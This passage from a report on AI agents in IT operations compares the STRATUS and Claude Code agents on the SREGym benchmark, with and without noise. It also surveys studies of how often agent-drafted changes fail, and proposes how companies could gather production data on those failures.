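Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, built a harder benchmark with 90 problems. The team includes several of STRATUS's developers. It retested STRATUS with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared it with the general coding agent Claude Code on the same model. In some runs, the researchers added noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances that the agents had to ignore. These are the shares of failures repaired:

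| Agent | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, all 90 problems | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| STRATUS, 13 problems of new types | 59.0% | 30.8% |
| Claude Code, all 90 problems | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Claude Code, 13 problems of new types | 74.4% | 76.9% |

STRATUS did slightly better in quiet conditions but much worse with noise, which is the more realistic test. The agents differ in too many ways to say why. The new problems included disk errors and overloads that continue after their cause is gone, both of which are closer to real outages than a single wrong setting is.

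Clark and colleagues also checked whether the agents had correctly diagnosed the faults they repaired. Without noise, STRATUS got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 54.8% of runs, so about 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. A successful emergency change is therefore weak evidence that its stated justification was correct. After the service recovers, the shop should have a person investigate the cause and submit any permanent fix as a normal change.

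STRATUS's method makes little sense for routine work such as changing the connection limit. The shop has time to find the standby problem on a copy, so there is no reason to let customers encounter it first. The method suits a service that is already failing, and only for actions the agent can reverse.

### Missing field data

Nobody appears to have published field data in 2026 on how often changes that agents draft or carry out succeed in production. Several studies measure something related:

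- *Builds.* *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) examines agents' edits to the settings of build pipelines, which test and package code. Success rates differed by only 0.72 percentage points between pull requests that changed these settings and ones that didn't. A successful build can still fail in production.
- *Acceptance.* *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) studies more than 33,000 pull requests by agents and asks why people didn't merge some of them. The most common pattern was that reviewers never engaged with the request, which says little about its quality.
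- *Simulation.* In *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), AI-generated code raises the change failure rate of a highly capable team from 1.8% to 3.2%. The figures come from a model, not from real teams.
- *Opinion.* Harness (2026), which sells software for delivering code, surveyed 700 engineers and managers. Of those who used AI coding tools several times a day, 69% said that AI-generated code frequently, nearly always or always caused their teams deployment problems.
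- *Industry averages.* DX's *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* finds that change failure rates have become more volatile, with many organisations now up to three percentage points away from a 4% benchmark. These rates cover changes in general, not agents' changes alone.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a broad research review, finds the same gap in a related field, where the evidence for recommendations on reliably running agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

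Companies that use change requests already collect most of the missing data. They would also need to mark which requests an agent drafted, have someone other than the implementer grade the outcomes, and compare those outcomes with the outcomes of human-drafted requests of similar type and risk. But a company would need about 1,400 agent-drafted requests and as many human-drafted ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1.6% to 3.2% at the usual 5% significance level. The shop might take years to reach that number, but the firms in the FCA's study averaged 35,000 changes a year.
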